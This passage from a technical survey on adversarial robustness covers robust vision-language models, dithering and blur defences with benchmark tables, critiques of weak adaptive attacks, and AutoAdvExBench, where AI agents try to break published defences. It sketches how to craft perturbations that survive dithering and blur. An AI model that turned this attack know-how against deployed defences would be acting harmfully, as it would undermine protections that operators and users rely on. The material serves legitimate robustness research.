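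The Attack-Bard photographs contain changes of up to 16/255, which exceed the training budgets of both robust models. When the models answered immediately, Delta2-LLaVA did as well on the altered photographs as on the originals, and FARE-LLaVA lost less than six points. But these changes came from attacks on other models, so a white-box attack at 16/255 would be a much harder test.

On the original photographs, both robust models scored seven or eight points below the ordinary one. A developer whose users rarely face attacks may not accept that loss. Delta2-LLaVA scored much better under attack than the other robust model, yet lost about as much accuracy on the original photographs, at least in this small set of 200 images.

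### From classification to segmentation and detection of unfamiliar inputs

Segmentation is a stricter test of whether robustness carries over, because the encoder has to get details right all over the image. DDC-AT failed completely against the SEA attacks of Croce and colleagues at 8/255. The segmentation network that withstood them had started from a robust ImageNet backbone.

The segmentation network's pixel accuracy dropped by 21 points, about the same as the 20 points that the record holder loses on CIFAR-10. But its mIoU fell by more than half, so the remaining robustness is probably concentrated in large, easy areas such as background. The result shows that a robust backbone is a good starting point. It does not show that the backbone's robustness would survive ordinary retraining, because the network also had further adversarial training for its new task.

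A similar pattern appears in out-of-distribution detection. ATD needed both a robust feature extractor and adversarial training of the detector itself. When both familiar and unfamiliar images were attacked, TRADES, which trains only for robust classification, did far better than undefended detectors but slightly worse than guessing.

### Dithering instead of retraining

Belousov and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not suit a frozen encoder, because changing the encoder would mean retraining the whole vision-language model. They instead change the image before it reaches the encoder. FARE is a partial counterexample to their argument, but it still requires computation and access to the weights.

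Floyd–Steinberg dithering is an old printing technique that reduces the number of colour levels. With three levels per colour, each value becomes 0, 0.5 or 1. The algorithm rounds each pixel's values in turn and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels it has not yet processed. For example, a value of 0.60 becomes 0.5, and the remaining 0.10 is shared among those neighbours. This roughly preserves the local average colour but scrambles the exact pattern of small changes. An optional blur then smooths the dots.

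Each cell in the table shows the result on unaltered images, followed by the result under SIA, the strongest of the three attacks in the study, with a budget of 3/255. The PaliGemma column covers questions that are neither yes/no nor about numbers.

| Treatment | DINOv2, classification accuracy | DINOv2, segmentation mIoU | PaliGemma, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 / 0.4 | 79.3 / 21.3 | 77.1 / 32.7 |
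| Blur alone | 90.8 / 69.7 | 71.2 / 57.5 | 66.9 / 61.5 |
| Strong diffusion denoising | 80.6 / 79.4 | 61.3 / 61.5 | 50.9 / 50.4 |
| Dithering, three levels | 91.7 / 75.2 | 73.0 / 60.8 | 69.2 / 62.2 |
| Dithering and blur | 90.8 / 79.6 | 72.1 / 64.6 | 66.9 / 61.7 |

Dithering with blur protects DINOv2 about as well as diffusion denoising and reduces accuracy on ordinary images much less. However, blur alone provides most of the benefit, and adding dithering to blur raises PaliGemma's score under attack by less than one point. Every treatment also makes PaliGemma noticeably worse at ordinary questions.

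Larger encoders tolerated dithering better. In a test of finding photographs of the same building, the small DINOv2 and a version with 300 million parameters both had a mean average precision of almost zero under the SIA attack, so extra parameters alone did not help. Three-level dithering without blur raised the score to 72.0% for the small model and 88.9% for the larger one, the same as the larger model's score with no attack or defence.

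These attackers did not know about the defence. Belousov and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of SIA on DINOv2. During the search, this attack sometimes rounded the image to a few colour levels, but it ignored the rounding when computing the gradient. With dithering and blur applied, classification accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 77.3%. The PaliGemma figures all come from attacks that did not account for the defence.

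The adaptive attack was probably too weak. As described, it simulates the rounding but not the blur, and against blur alone it lowered accuracy only from 69.7% to 67.4%. An attacker can differentiate exactly through the blur and then through DINOv2, so an attack designed for that combination should lower accuracy much further. Half of the settings tried were also unsuitable because they rounded the image at every step, which left even the undefended model with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 0.4% under ordinary SIA.

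A better attack would search for changes that vary slowly across the image. Dithering preserves local averages and blur preserves coarse patterns, so these changes should survive both. Until someone tries this, the 77.3% should be read as a loose upper limit, like the first results for the multi-resolution ensemble.

### AI agents that test defences

About three months passed before anyone publicly re-tested the multi-resolution ensemble, and the corrected result took longer. Many defences are never re-tested, because breaking them takes expert time and brings little credit. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce images that defeat the defence. The benchmark then measures the defence's accuracy on those images.

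Carlini and colleagues started from almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server in ten years and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could run the defences from only 46 of these papers (51 implementations), mainly because the others needed outdated software or lacked instructions. Other attempts at re-testing may meet the same problem, since even an expert with a good attack can't easily test a defence that no longer runs.

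The benchmark also includes 24 defences rewritten as clear exercises for students. In the first version, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on the real defences broke 21% of them. The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, while the best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%.

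The two Claude models did about equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. Progress on such exercises is therefore a poor guide to progress on research code. All these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. Models from late 2026 are much better at long programming tasks and would probably break more defences.

Attacks on some of the defences were already published, so a model might have seen them in training. This probably did not inflate the first scores much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results. A break in the benchmark is also not conclusive evidence against a defence, because Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences with poor settings.

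Faster testing would make weak defences easier to spot before others build on them. Researchers would still need to check the attack, because an agent could exceed the perturbation budget by accident, as Zhang and colleagues did. A short program that compares each attacked image with its original would catch that error.
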